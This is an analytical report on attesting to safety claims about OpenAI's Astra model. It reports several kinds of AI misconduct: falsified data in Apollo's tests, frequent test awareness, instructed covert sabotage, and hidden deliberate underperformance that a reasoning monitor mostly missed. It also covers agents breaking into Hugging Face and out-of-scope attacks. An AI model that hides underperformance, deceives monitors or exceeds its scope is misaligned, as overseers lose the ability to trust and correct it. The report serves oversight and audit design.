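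Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting, Astra's reasoning included statements that it was being tested. Apollo published these rates but concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given the frequent test awareness and the short testing period.

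### Monitoring and the biological claim

OpenAI admits that Astra is harder to monitor, and how much harder depends on what the monitor has access to. When OpenAI instructed the model to commit secret sabotage during coding work, a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions caught nearly every successful attempt. OpenAI's production system did less well at giving such cases the priority that alerts its security team.

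Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one. OpenAI told the models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's faked mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. OpenAI has mostly seen this behaviour when models were instructed to do it, so the result is stronger evidence that Astra can hide underperformance than that it tends to.

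AISI checked parts of the claim. It found that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a human about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors have less to read when a model can do more without writing anything down. AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and made no claim about how well people can monitor it overall.

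These results weaken the biological claim. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, meaning that it might give novices meaningful help with known threats, and relies on refusals and filters to prevent this. It also claims that Astra falls short of Critical, the level at which a model could help experts create new threats or complete the whole engineering process without people.

To support its claim that Astra isn't Critical, OpenAI used four tests of predicting the results of biological experiments. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four, even in versions that don't refuse requests. OpenAI set the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, also tested Astra and recorded the highest scores it has seen so far on two virology tests. Those scores support treating Astra as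 High but do little to show that it isn't Critical.

Astra scored 0.0% on another test, which OpenAI is retiring, that involves identifying which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. The drop probably has a mundane explanation, such as a flaw in the test or a change in how the model answers. But the model can underperform without anyone noticing, so an auditor should read the transcripts before treating the zero as reassuring.

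### Why the certificate must name the method

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. A buyer who compares this with a rival's score needs to know whether both models had the same computing limit and supporting software. AISI has shown that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured ability, and OpenAI warns that different supporting software could bring out behaviour that its own tests of Astra missed.

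If a certificate gave only "99.9% on ARC-AGI-3", the buyer could not make that comparison. For a dangerous ability, the assessor should report the highest score from any set-up, because an attacker will use the best set-up available.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on how the test is scored. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, or 63%. It refused or only partly answered some of the others, and OpenAI counts those as correct so as not to underestimate the model. That raises the score to 90%, above a threshold of 80%. The rule is sensible, but a certificate that omitted it could report the model as either above or below the threshold.

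AISI's rate for out-of-scope attacks also varies between accounts. The system card gives 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, for instructions that didn't mention internet access, and 2 of 500 for instructions that more clearly ruled it out. The 29.2% figure came later, on 28 September. A reader needs the exact set-up behind each number before concluding that the model changed.

The product has also changed since the launch. On 29 September OpenAI added a system card appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An assessor who had tested Astra as a chatbot would not have covered them. By mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version of that model and that customers got one with tighter safeguards.

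### What OpenAI says about its own conduct

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. OpenAI writes that on 28 August it restarted a large run "previously paused after the new safety and security requirements were put in place". It almost certainly means that the requirements came before the restart, although the literal meaning is that they came before the pause.

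Even on that reading, a company can put a requirement in place a month before its systems meet it. An auditor would ask for the list of requirements, the date each control began working and the log of the training run. Smaller-scale work had continued under stricter controls in the meantime, so the claim covers one large run, not all training. *Path to Astra* names no outside body that checked the claim.

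Compliance with the Preparedness Framework is hard to separate from adequacy because OpenAI claims both in one sentence, writing that it believes the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release under the framework. A private auditor can check whether OpenAI ran the required evaluations, applied safeguards to both internal and customer use, and recorded its decision before the launch. The auditor could also check whether any work with Astra continued without the required safeguards after the night of 6 August, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. According to the system card, OpenAI paused non-compliant work until it met the new rules, so there should be a record of when each job stopped.

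But the auditor cannot attest that the safeguards minimise the risk "sufficiently". AISI, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular each tested part of the model's abilities or behaviour. Their combined findings would not show how much risk remains with the filters on, or how much of it the public should accept.

### The completed table

The table applies the decision procedure to all eight claims. The allocations are this reference's own, and neither OpenAI nor any of the assessors proposed them. N stands for a number the assessor would fill in, and the expiry dates apply only if nothing voids the attestation earlier.

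| Claim | Best assessor (own allocation) | Access needed | Form of words | Expiry | Decline? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra reaches the Critical cyber level | Joint: private firms for flaws in common software, a state body for critical systems | A version with safeguards off, a large computing budget, isolated test systems | "With safeguards off, this version took control of our test network in N of N runs" | None for that version, as a success stays a success | No |
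| The public version refuses advanced cyber requests | Private, with a public body making the appointment | The product as sold, with permission to keep attacking it | "In N weeks, N testers obtained no working exploit from the public version" | One month, or the next change to the filters | Only the unqualified "refuses" |
| Astra stays within scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Private for a named test; nobody for conduct in general | Both models, with and without filters; raw reasoning | "In this test, Astra left its scope in N% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in N%" | The next update to either model | Yes, for the general ranking |
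| OpenAI can still monitor the reasoning | Private for staged tests; nobody for monitoring in general | Raw reasoning, the actual monitors, permission to stage misconduct | "The monitor caught N of N staged violations, except for deliberate underperformance, where it missed most" | The next training run or change to the monitor | Yes, for the general claim |
| Astra is below Critical in biology | Joint for the test scores; nobody for the level | Versions that don't refuse, unpublished laboratory data, some classified knowledge | "Astra scored N on these four tests. We express no conclusion on the level" | Three months, or further training | Yes, until a valid threshold exists |
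| Security requirements came before the restart | Private | Dated requirements, system records, the training log, engineers | "In our opinion, all N listed controls were working before the run resumed on 28 August" | None, as the event is past | No |
| OpenAI kept to its framework | Private, with a public body making the appointment | The framework in force, decision records, staff, internal versions | "In our opinion, OpenAI completed every listed step before 3 September, except N" | None for this release | Only the word "sufficiently" |
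| The remaining risk is acceptable | Nobody; an accountable official decides | All the findings above, for the official | "We express no conclusion on whether the remaining risk is acceptable" | The official sets a date for review | Yes |

### Where a reasonable reader would allocate differently

The choice between state and private testers is closest for the refusal test. A successful jailbreak of a Critical model could produce a working attack on real software, so someone worried about leaks would prefer a state body to hold the results. The table favours private testers because anyone can use the public product, and criminals will be testing it too. One compromise would be to have private teams run the test on government premises.

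The state could do all the work of attesting to the cyber level. AISI already has the test networks and has no sales to protect, and its colleagues at the National Cyber Security Centre know how real organisations defend themselves. One could equally argue from Irregular's work that private firms can do most of it. The answer probably depends on whether "critical systems" means browsers or power stations.

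Some readers would argue that nobody should attest to the monitoring claim, because a model that can hide deliberate underperformance might also behave well in staged tests and evade the monitor later. The table keeps the narrower attestation because it is still worth finding out whether the monitor misses staged violations. The exception for underperformance must appear in the same sentence as the result, or customers will assume the attestation has no exceptions.

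Supporters of the FRONTIER Act would let a licensed private assessor judge the remaining risk. OpenAI made this judgment alone, and they could argue that an outsider with imperfect methods would be better than none. But an outsider could criticise OpenAI's argument without attesting to its conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic's.

The choice of who should attest to compliance is the one most likely to change with the law, because for now OpenAI can set a private auditor's terms, as it did with its embedded assessors. If OpenAI isn't expected to hand over the records of early August voluntarily, a state body that can demand them should attest to the claim, at least until a statute gives private auditors the same right.
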